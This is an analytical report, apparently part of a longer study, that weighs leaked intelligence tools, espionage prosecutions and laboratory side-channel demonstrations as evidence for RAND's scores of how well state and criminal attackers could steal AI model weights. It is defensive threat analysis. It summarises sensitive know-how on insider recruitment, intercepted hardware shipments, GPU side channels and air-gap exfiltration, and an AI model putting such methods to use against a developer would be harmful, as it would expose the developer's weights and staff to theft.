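An evaluator can't adjust an attack's points for a tool that an intelligence agency has kept secret. Outsiders usually learn about such tools because a victim catches one in use or because someone leaks it. A victim sees only what the attackers used against it, and perhaps only because they made a mistake. A leak can expose a large part of an agency's inventory at once, sometimes with the agency's own notes on how well the tools work. Leaks are therefore some of the best public evidence on OC4 and OC5, the two state classes in RAND's grid.

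### The Snowden documents and the NSA catalog

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's internal documents. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers. The collection included the classified budget that is the source of the figure of 231 US cyber operations in 2011.

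The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), which carries the Washington Post's report on the budget, also describes GENIE, a $652 million project. Its staff broke into foreign networks and left implants, hidden software that keeps a machine under US control. SecurityWeek reports that the project had about 21,200 implants in 2008 and was expected to control at least 85,000 by the end of 2013.

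Outsiders had known that the United States carried out cyberattacks, but not how many. The Hindu notes that the first evidence of the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment site emerged only in 2010, because of a technical error. The budget listed 231 operations for 2011 alone.

The 231 operations probably leave out much of the spying, though, which is the part most like stealing weights. US agencies generally call an operation "offensive" if it manipulates, disrupts or destroys something, and they classify copying secrets separately.

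In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published 49 pages of an NSA product catalog written in 2008 and 2009. Nobody has publicly identified the source, who may not have been Snowden, although people often count the catalog among his documents. It offered NSA hackers implants for firewalls, servers and phones from well-known manufacturers, ordinary-looking connectors with hidden radios, and equipment for reading a computer screen from a distance. Prices ran from nothing to $250,000. Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2013) wrote in *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* that the catalog confirmed "years of speculation" about whether agencies had back doors into everyday electronics.

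*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA article, describes how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, added implants and sent the packages on to the buyers. One such device, bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, made contact with the NSA several months later. The NSA then discovered that the country's mobile phone network, which it had never had access to before, ran through the same equipment. The article ranks interceptions among the most productive operations of the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations.

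The Syrian company's case is worrying for an AI developer that buys thousands of servers. Checking the supplier's reputation would not have helped the company, because the supplier may have done nothing wrong.

A leaked NSA slide titled "Google Cloud Exploitation" is even closer to an AI developer's situation. It marks where the public internet met Google's internal network, which carried user data unencrypted at the time. Many people had assumed that a large American technology company's private links were out of reach. Google began encrypting the traffic on its internal network soon afterwards.

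### The Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing tools from the "Equation Group", a hacking team that most researchers believe belongs to the NSA. Some names in the files matched names in the catalog, which helped convince researchers that the tools were genuine.

The largest release came on April 14, 2017. It included EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for Microsoft Windows. RAND cites reports that the NSA had found the flaw years before anyone made it public. These reports suggest that an agency can keep a valuable flaw in widely used software to itself for years, which one could reasonably have doubted before the leak.

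None of the exploits was still a zero-day at the time of the release, according to Rapid7's *The Shadow Brokers Leaked Exploits FAQ* (2017). Many targeted older systems, and fixes for four of the exploits had been available for a month. Even so, Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) counted more than 400,000 computers, in about 150 countries, that attackers had infected with one of the leaked tools before the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017.

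The episode also suggests that a patient insider could carry out model weights too large to move easily through a narrow network connection. Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked with Tailored Access Operations, was for a time the lead suspect in the leak. Prosecutors accused him of taking about 50 terabytes of data from the NSA, and he later pleaded guilty to retaining national defense information. It is still unclear whether the Shadow Brokers got any of their material from him.

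In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish files from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) under the name Vault 7. RAND, citing the Washington Post, says they showed zero-day access to iPhones and Android phones, Windows, Mac and Linux computers, several makes of router, and the main web browsers. The files revealed how broad this access was, even at an agency that isn't the main American collector of electronic intelligence, though no single item would have astonished a specialist.

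The Vault 7 files gave no sign that the CIA could break the encryption of the popular messaging apps. It read encrypted messages by taking over phones instead.

### Contractors, recruits and a stolen iPhone tool

These American leaks date from 2013 to 2017. The later ones are more varied, and most of them reveal less about technique.

In February 2024 someone posted the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub, including staff chats, contracts, sales material and product manuals. The company worked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies and had data from foreign governments and telecommunications firms, yet its employees complained of low pay and its managers worried about finding customers. US prosecutors said in 2025 that i-Soon charged the agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The leak showed that Chinese state hacking includes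 a crowded market of small suppliers and is not one disciplined organization.

These prices are far below OC4's $10 million ceiling. Some of i-Soon's work looks more like that of a crime syndicate with a government customer, so a state hacker isn't necessarily OC4. The leak provides little evidence of what China's own agencies can do against a target they consider very important.

The most important technical leak of 2026 so far is Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits that Google's threat researchers disclosed on March 3. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) concludes that the United States built it and that others leaked or stole it and resold it to people who used it to steal cryptocurrency. iVerify's co-founder is more cautious in Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026), which quotes him as finding "similarities" to tools from attackers affiliated with the US government. *Possible US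 Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) cites TechCrunch's report that two former employees of the American contractor L3Harris said its hacking division had at least partly developed the kit. An employee of that division seems to have sold it to the Russian government.

If this account is right, a state-grade tool ended up with ordinary thieves. A developer that prepares only for OC3 attackers can't assume that every attack that now requires OC4 capabilities will stay out of their reach.

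*Leaked Russian Cyber-Operations Training Materials* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on leaked records from Bauman, a technical university in Moscow. The records describe a regular route from student recruitment into Russian military cyber units. The report links one 2024 graduate to the unit known as Sandworm, which researchers associate with the destructive NotPetya attack of 2017. It also warns that a posting to a unit doesn't prove that a graduate took part in any particular operation. The records support the idea that Russia has a large, renewable cyber workforce, but they don't justify a score for any row of the grid.

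### Budgets and headcounts

RAND uses several figures to convey how much states invest, and they vary a lot in quality:

- The US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion to training.
- China has more than 175,000 hackers, a number that a former FBI director implied in testimony to Congress but didn't state.
- North Korea allegedly spends between 10% and 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. RAND's source for this is a 2015 news story about a defector.

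The American budget of $3.7 billion fits RAND's classes fairly well. It would pay for 370 OC4 operations at the ceiling of $10 million each, or for 100 of them and two OC5 operations at $1 billion each, with $700 million left over. This is only a rough check, because the budget leaves out the spy agencies and much of it surely went to defense and administration.

The leaks offer less support for the top of the OC5 range. GENIE cost $652 million and aimed to control 85,000 machines, or under $8,000 per machine. This worldwide program of break-ins cost less than RAND allows for a single top-priority operation, and North Korea's entire alleged cyber budget is also below that amount. No leak discussed here documents a state spending a billion dollars on one operation, though states may well do so when the stakes are high enough.

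### Which scores the leaks support

| Attack vector | OC4 | OC5 | Main leaks | How much they support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 5 | 5 | Shadow Brokers, Vault 7, Coruna | Strong evidence |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 4 | 5 | Vault 7 | Strong for the United States, indirect for other states |
| Services and equipment the company uses | 5 | 5 | NSA article on intercepted shipments | Strong evidence |
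| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 4 | 5 | Snowden documents | Strong evidence |
| Intentional backdoors | 2 | 2 | Snowden documents | Strong evidence of attempts, with mixed success |
| Reaching networks cut off from the internet | 2 | 4 | NSA catalog | The equipment existed; its success rate is unknown |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 4 | NSA catalog | Indirect: someone had to install some of the devices |
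| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 | NSA catalog | Some evidence, for screens and keyboards rather than AI servers |
| Bribery, extortion and planted employees | 3–4 | 5 | | Little or none |
| Armed break-in and military takeover | 1–2 | 2–4 | | None |
| The five AI-specific vectors | 2–5 | 3–5 | | None |

Both state classes score only 2 for backdoors, even though the Snowden documents show that the NSA worked on them, because planting a flaw in a widely used security product takes years of influence over a manufacturer or a standards body. A few states manage this occasionally, but that doesn't mean they have a backdoor ready in whatever login system a particular AI company uses.

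The two-point difference between OC4 and OC5 on disconnected networks is unlikely to come from the cost of equipment. The catalog offered hardware that could make a computer reachable by radio, at prices well within an OC4 budget, and a catalog suggests routine supply rather than a one-off effort. The difference more likely reflects the difficulty of getting a device into the right room, a problem that agents on the ground have to solve again for each building in what specialists call a close-access operation. The leaks contain much more about the devices than about the people who planted them.

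The case that China has zero-days at scale rests mostly on public information. Researchers there must report the flaws they find to the government, and Nevo told 80,000 Hours that the government passes them to its hackers. Nevo estimated that China therefore has "dozens or hundreds or, I don't know exactly how many". This is good evidence of access, but a score of 5 also depends on how many of those flaws are in software that an AI developer runs.

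### From a tool to a score

A leaked tool is mainly evidence about one of the three probabilities behind a RAND score, the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. Suppose an agency has an exploit that works 90% of the time against a product that 30% of companies use, and would risk using it on a given target 80% of the time. The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 22%, which is just enough for a score of 2.

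If the agency instead has exploits for five such products, each used by 30% of companies independently of the others, the chance that a company uses at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance of success then rises to about 60%, on the border between a 3 and a 4. The breadth of Vault 7 therefore matters more than any one exploit in it. This also means a developer can improve its odds by running less software.

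Leaks rarely include success rates, but *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013) reproduces an extract from *Der Spiegel* that gives one. According to an internal document cited there, one method of infecting a person's computer through manipulated web pages had a success rate of over 50%, especially in combination with LinkedIn. The extract also notes that the agency's equipment was at times "too slow to win the race" against the genuine website.

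A rate just over 50% would be a 3 on RAND's scale, but the document counts infected computers, while RAND counts steps toward the weights. The NSA also chose whom to attack this way, presumably favoring people it expected the method to work on. Agencies can also try again with another employee. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time.

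Internal documents can exaggerate, too. The NSA article on intercepted shipments reads like an advertisement to colleagues. It describes one success and doesn't give the number of implants that never connected back to the NSA.

Another difficulty is that the leaked tools are old. The catalog was already at least four years old when it appeared and is now about 17. Coruna worked on versions of the iPhone's software up to one from December 2023, so it was more than two years out of date when Google disclosed it. Most of the products and flaws in these leaks are gone, but an agency that could build such tools in 2008 is presumably at least as capable now. Some old tools can also be adapted to newer targets. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* notes that someone modified one leaked exploit to work on newer versions of Cisco's software.

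Leaks are better evidence of attackers' skill than of current weaknesses, and nearly all the detailed ones concern a single country. China and Russia probably have tools of similar quality in at least some areas. RAND notes that Chinese state hackers obtained one NSA exploit and used it at least four years before its discovery. That shows they could acquire an American tool, but not that they could match the whole catalog. Rating every state in the OC5 column as if it had the NSA's capabilities therefore relies on an assumption.

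### How far secrecy can support a high score

Historical cases give some support to RAND's argument that public evidence understates what states can do, because states hide most of their best operations. IBM had found differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it, but academic researchers didn't publish it until the late 1980s. American officials knew during the Second World War that equipment could leak secrets through its emissions, but the first unclassified paper on such attacks came out in 1985. The Snowden documents later revealed a far larger program of break-ins than outsiders had expected.

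A sceptic can reply that nothing could lower a score under this argument, because a known case counts as evidence that states can do something and the absence of cases counts as evidence that they hide it well. The historical examples are also selective. People remember the discoveries that agencies made first, while agencies keep their failures as secret as their successes. Today's public security industry is also far larger than the academic cryptography of the 1970s, so the agencies' lead may have shrunk.

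Some arithmetic helps separate the good part of RAND's argument from the bad. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state can carry out some attack. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that public evidence would have appeared by now if the state can, and no chance otherwise. Finding no evidence should then lower the analyst's estimate from 50% to 44%. If the chance of evidence appearing were 90% instead, the same lack of evidence should lower the estimate to 9%.

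Because top-tier attackers work in secret, a lack of public evidence that they use a route shouldn't lower its score by much, but secrecy isn't a reason to raise the score either. An analyst who wants to give side-channel attacks a 4 instead of a 3 needs positive evidence, such as a demonstration, a leak or an account from someone who has seen a secret operation.

The leaks also give a rough test of whether states are always far ahead of public estimates, and the results are mixed. The scale of the Snowden programs exceeded expectations, the catalog largely confirmed suspicions, and Vault 7 showed a very wide range of tools but no broken encryption. The i-Soon files made one part of Chinese state hacking look less impressive. The sample is small, and leakers and journalists prefer surprising material, so if anything it should overstate how often states exceed expectations.

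The leaked tools support a moderate upward adjustment to estimates that rely only on detected attacks. RAND's scores also draw on interviews with national security officials, who may already have allowed for operations they couldn't discuss. A developer that sees a 3 in the OC5 column and plans for a 4 because states hide their best work could therefore be adjusting for the same hidden operations twice.

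## What espionage prosecutions show about recruiting insiders

The leaked hacking tools contain almost no evidence about how spies recruit people, so analysts mostly rely on court records to study recruitment. These records are relevant to three rows of RAND's grid: bribery, extortion and candidate placement (getting an agent hired). RAND rates bribery and extortion each at 1 for the two weakest classes, OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. It rates candidate placement at 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5.

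A good case file shows who approached whom, what they offered, what the employee took, how long the scheme lasted and how someone discovered it. Companies rarely publish such details voluntarily. Trial evidence is the most reliable because the defense has had a chance to challenge it. An indictment is only an accusation, and prosecutors' press releases tend to present the strongest version of the case.

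US law also distinguishes theft of trade secrets, which can benefit anyone, from economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, and he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

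The Wire China reports that Google passed its suspicions to the FBI within days. Agents searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, about 20 months after the copying began.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. That summer Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had earlier ruled that prosecutors didn't need to show that a government had sponsored the theft, so the evidence of a link to the state fell short of even a fairly lenient test. Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after most of the copying.

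The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

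Ding's case is good evidence that one employee can quietly take a lot of material over many months, even at a company with a large security team. It only weakly supports the bribery row. A job offer could count as a bribe, but the Justice Department doesn't say that the Chinese company asked for Google's files, so Ding may have acted on his own initiative.

### An intelligence officer and his recruits

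Yanjun Xu's job was to recruit people for the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency, where he was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how Xu used false names, front companies and universities to meet employees of aviation companies, often by inviting them to lecture in China.

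In March 2017 an employee of GE Aviation in Cincinnati received such an invitation. The employee gave the talk two months later and met Xu, who, with others, paid the employee a stipend and travel costs. After the trip the FBI took over the employee's side of the correspondence. Xu asked for design details of an engine fan module that no other company had managed to copy, and received a two-page document that GE had agreed to release. He then asked for a list of the files on the employee's work computer. In April 2018 he traveled with cash to meet the employee in Belgium, where police arrested him. A US jury convicted him in 2021, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors didn't charge the employee, according to Flying's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage*.

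Xu had more success with an earlier operation, in which he recruited insiders at a French engine maker's plant in China. In 2013, on his orders, one of them planted malware on a visiting French colleague's work computer to reach the company's network in France. This case is closer to weight theft than Ding's because the insider didn't have to carry anything out of the building. One infected computer gave the hackers initial access, which can be enough to count as a success in RAND's grid.

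Both operations depended on access to people in China, though. The French company had a plant there, and the GE employee traveled there. Xu's colleagues also hacked or copied computers that visitors left in their hotel rooms when they went to dinner. The Ministry would have a harder time with a developer that has no office in China and doesn't let staff take work devices there.

Xu also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago whom he registered as an agent in January 2014. Ji joined the US Army in May 2016 through a program for foreigners with useful skills such as fluent Chinese, and planned to get citizenship and then a top-secret clearance. He told an undercover FBI agent about his access to military bases, and a jury convicted him in 2022. Getting Ji into the army took 28 months from his registration, more than twice the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and he still didn't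 have the clearance. If other placements are this slow, that would help explain why the row rises from 3 to 5 for OC5, whose operations can take years.

### Bribes from officials and criminals

In 2019, US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as Saudi agents. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* alleges that they gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government. A Saudi official had given Abouammo a luxury watch and about $300,000. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, but an appeals court later ordered a new sentencing. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him.

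A crime syndicate with the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 category could have paid that bribe three times over. But a government official can offer more than money, and an employee may trust a government more than a gang to protect them afterwards.

Fewer public cases involve criminals bribing staff at technology companies, and their outcomes are mixed. In 2020 a Russian, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malware for a group that planned to extort the company. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and was sentenced to time served. In 2025 criminals succeeded in bribing overseas customer-support workers for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who handed over data on roughly 69,000 customers.

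Support workers are much cheaper to bribe than AI researchers. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok models to OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that Li had just sold about $7 million of company stock. A syndicate could hardly tempt someone with that much money, even with its entire budget. It would do better to look for a contractor, a junior administrator or someone with debts. Developers should probably start by watching the lowest-paid people with sensitive access.

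### A recorder in a meeting room

The allegations in the most recent case at a leading AI developer have not yet been tested in court. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in the company's executive conference room, and the company believes someone installed it two days earlier. On October 9, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the charge carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

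Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. He is now free on bond, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to Combs (2026), *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

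Even if every allegation is true, an analyst could not classify the case without knowing when Alfozan's relationship with Saudi officials began. If the officials arranged for him to apply to OpenAI, the case belongs in the candidate placement row. If they approached him after he joined, it belongs under bribery, or under extortion if they threatened him. The recorder belongs in the eavesdropping row. Prosecutors don't have to establish when or how the relationship began to prove the charge, so even a conviction might leave the question open.

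In another recent case involving Google, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) charges three people with conspiracy, 12 counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. Prosecutors brought the theft charges under the law that doesn't require a foreign government to benefit, perhaps because of Ding's case.

### North Korean remote workers

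North Korea's remote-worker schemes are the most direct test of the candidate-placement row. Thousands of North Korean IT workers have applied for jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities. They mainly aim to earn wages for the government, but some have also stolen data or cryptocurrency.

North Korean remote IT workers often need a helper in the country where they claim to live. Christina Chapman, an Arizona resident, received laptops from employers and kept them running at home so that the workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. In June 2025, prosecutors described another scheme in which a worker overseas reached export-controlled files at a California defense contractor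 that develops AI-powered equipment.

These cases suggest that the score of 1 for OC3 may be too low. A state runs the whole program, but one placement needs little more than a competent programmer, a false identity and a helper with room to keep a laptop, and the wages cover the costs. A crime syndicate with ten professionals and several months could presumably copy the method. US agencies had warned about the workers since 2022, but most of the prosecutions came too late to influence RAND's experts.

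A success rate can't be calculated from the 309 companies, because nobody has published the number of applications that failed. Suppose each false applicant has a 3% chance of getting a useful job at a particular company, independently of the others. A syndicate that sends four applicants then has an 11% chance of placing at least one, which is a 1 on RAND's scale. A state agency that sends 20 has a 46% chance, which is a 3. An attacker would need to send 53 to pass 80% and reach a 5. So the published scores could all be right if the classes of attacker differ mainly in how many convincing applicants they can supply. If the chance per applicant were 10%, the syndicate would have a 34% chance with its four applicants, which is a 2.

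Assuming that attempts are independent favors the attacker, since a company that catches two false applicants will look harder at the third. A frontier laboratory that interviews people in person and expects them at the office should also be much harder to enter than the average company in RAND's table. Even so, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 stock market filing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more attempts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

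### How the cases bear on the scores

| Case | Likely class | Row | Bearing on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | OC3, as a lone insider | Bribery | Little, since no recruiter appears in the evidence |
| Xu and GE Aviation | OC4 | Bribery | A failure |
| Xu and the French engine maker | OC4 | Bribery | Supports the 4, on the state's own soil |
| Ji in the US Army | OC4, apart from the time it took | Placement | Fits a 3: he got in but not to the secrets |
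| Abouammo at Twitter | OC4 | Bribery | Supports the 4 |
| Kriuchkov and Tesla | OC3 | Bribery | A failure |
| Coinbase support workers | OC3 | Bribery | Supports the 4 for low-paid staff |
| Alfozan at OpenAI | OC4, if the allegations are true | Placement or bribery | None until more is known |
| North Korean workers | OC4 program, OC3-sized placements | Placement | Supports the 3 for OC4, strains the 1 for OC3 |

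None of these cases shows anyone blackmailing an employee, so the extortion scores rest on expert judgment and evidence from elsewhere. None clearly belongs in OC5 either. A score of 5 for bribery at that level is plausible, because an agency that can work for years can approach one employee after another, but no court has documented such a campaign against an AI developer.

### The cases that never reach court

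Larger collections of cases help only a little. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, listed 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and early 2023. Where the researchers could identify who was responsible, about half were Chinese military or government employees, and only about a tenth were non-Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Nearly half of the instances involved hacking. The list includes only cases that became public, so it can't show how often recruitment works.

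*MIT Technology Review* (2021) found 77 cases with 148 defendants in the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Forty defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by late 2021, although many of the other cases were still open or involved people outside the reach of US courts.

Investigations are far more common than prosecutions. In 2020 the FBI's director said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every 10 hours, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI infrastructure secrets for Chinese ventures*. That comes to almost 900 a year. Many of those investigations surely found nothing. In others the FBI may have preferred to keep watching the suspect, or to avoid revealing in court how it got its information.

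Court records understate the number of thefts, because some spies are never caught, but they can overstate the success rate, which is what RAND scores. Employees who refuse a bribe often tell nobody, so those failed attempts don't reach court either. Suppose that spies approach 100 employees and 25 agree to help. Prosecutors later charge five of the 25, and one of the 75 refusals leads to an FBI sting. The public record then contains six cases, five of them successful, for an apparent success rate of 83%, although the real rate is 25%. On RAND's scale, 83% is a 5 and 25% is a 2.

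The records probably do mislead about skill in the direction people expect, since an analyst who took these cases as typical would imagine a clumsier opponent than a developer may face. Ding advertised the technology to investors while he still worked at Google, and Ji offered to photograph aircraft carriers for an undercover agent.

Some prosecutions were also wrong. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, with sharing restricted American technology with China. They dropped the case four months later, after experts explained that the drawings showed a different device. A dataset that counted indictments as thefts would include Xi, but counting only convictions would leave out Alzabarah, who never stood trial. It is safest to record the accusation, the outcome and the reason for the outcome separately. Ding's entry would then show that the theft was proven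 but a link to a government was not.

### Pages and terabytes

Most of these insiders took documents, which are small. Even at a generous megabyte per page, Ding's 2,000 pages come to two gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a model whose weights take up two terabytes. Ding spread the copying over 11 months. At the same average rate, copying two terabytes would take more than 900 years. Someone stealing weights would have to move data much faster, which gives the developer a far better chance of noticing.

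However, Harold Martin allegedly took 50 terabytes of NSA data, which suggests that size is only a partial protection. An insider can also help without carrying out any weights, by lending a password, weakening a setting or infecting a computer, as Xu's recruit did. The bribery row covers steps toward the weights, so cases of this kind support it better than the more numerous cases about stolen documents. To estimate the chance of a complete theft, a developer has to look at its own controls on copying.

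### How laboratories are responding

AI developers have started hiring people who used to run or hunt spies. Constantin, summarizing a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2026, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

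AI companies are also changing their buildings. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These restrictions reduce the number of people worth bribing, which may matter more than making each person harder to bribe, but they don't stop anyone from recruiting the researchers who work inside.

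Laboratories rely on vetting and monitoring to find recruited insiders, but monitoring can flag far more honest employees than spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom work for a foreign government. A monitoring system that flags four of the five, and only 1% of everyone else, would still flag about 50 honest people, so investigators would have to clear 12 or 13 of them for each spy they caught. If investigators treated foreign birth as a reason for suspicion, they would repeat the kind of mistake that critics saw in the China Initiative, and the company would lose researchers it needs. They would also miss any recruit born in the United States.

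Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights avoids much of this problem, because the rule applies to everyone, so no one is singled out. It also means a recruiter needs two people instead of one. If an agency has a 60% chance of recruiting any one suitable employee, it has a 36% chance of recruiting two particular employees, assuming the attempts are independent. That would lower the feasibility rating from 4 to 2. The agency's chances fall less if it can choose any two people from a large team, so the rule works best when few people can approve access.

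## Laboratory demonstrations and attacks seen in use

Court records and leaked files describe real-world attacks. Several rows of RAND's grid have few or no such cases, so the main public evidence for them is researchers' laboratory demonstrations. An analyst has to decide how much a laboratory success should raise a score, especially when the researchers owned the machine they attacked.

### A ladder of evidence

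Evidence that an attack works comes in roughly five grades. In the weakest, someone has only argued that the attack should work. In the second, researchers have made it work on their own equipment, and in the third, on a product that customers use. In the fourth, real attackers have used it. In the strongest, analysts also know which class of attacker used it.

RAND lists a vector if there is a known real case, if most of the commenting experts call it new but likely, or if several of them attest to secret cases. MITRE ATLAS, the American nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI systems, instead grades the evidence for each technique. Its *Updates* (2025) defines three labels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it.

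| Rung | RAND's ground for listing | ATLAS label |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Most commenting experts think it likely | None |
| Laboratory demonstration | Most commenting experts think it likely | Feasible |
| Demonstration on a production system | Most commenting experts think it likely | Demonstrated |
| Use in the wild | A known case, or several experts attest to a secret one | Realized |
| Use by an identified class of attacker | A known case, or several experts attest to a secret one | Realized |

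RAND sets a looser minimum standard, under which a vector can get a row before anyone has demonstrated it. It admitted several of the AI-specific vectors as new but likely. Most experts commented on only a minority of vectors, so the majority for a given row could have been three people out of five. Inclusion based on secret cases is even harder to check, because several experts may have heard about the same operation. RAND used this ground only for a small number of advanced state techniques that it would otherwise have had to leave out.

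ATLAS has stricter evidence standards but is less useful for filling in a grid. The same top label covers a teenager's prank and a foreign intelligence operation, so an analyst can't use it to decide which column to change. MITRE mainly intends the labels for setting priorities. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets defenders separate emerging threats from mature ones.

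Whether an attack counts as seen in use also depends on the target. RAND counts real-world use against any digital system, and side-channel attacks met that standard decades ago. The CIA, for example, used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine. The public evidence for side-channel attacks on the chips that run large AI models still comes from laboratories.

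### Side channels and isolated networks

RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel because such channels carry so little data. Stealing a key that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights is much easier. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. A real attacker would have to repeat the measurement many times to get a clean key, but this would still take far less time than leaking the weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment.

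Results on AI hardware are harder to generalize. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed physical side-channel attacks on neural networks and found that they depend heavily on the platform. The studies they reviewed also assumed different attackers with different aims, so success on one chip is weak evidence that an attack would work on another.

*Kraken* (2026) describes what its authors believe is the first proof of concept for detecting electromagnetic leakage at some distance from a graphics card running a language model, instead of right beside the chip. The card was an RTX 4090, a consumer product. The experiment shows that a signal escapes, which is far short of rebuilding a frontier model. *Kraken* also notes that when a company adapts an openly available model by changing a small subset of its weights, a thief needs only that subset. Models trained from scratch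 don't have this weakness.

In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers read the weights of small open models, about 16 gigabytes each, from a graphics chip's memory and used them to identify which of four model families the victim was running. The match within a family was nearly perfect. The attack assumes that attacker and victim use the same chip at the same time. A developer that keeps its most valuable models on its own dedicated machines removes that condition, so the result matters more to small companies that rent shared hardware.

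For isolated networks, there is stronger evidence of real-world use for simple methods than for ingenious ones. Academics have shown that malware already inside a disconnected computer can send data out by ultrasound, or by turning a cable or the memory into a radio transmitter. But RAND notes that data usually leaves such networks on USB drives. It cites the security company ESET's report on 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to cross air gaps over 15 years, all with suspected links to states.

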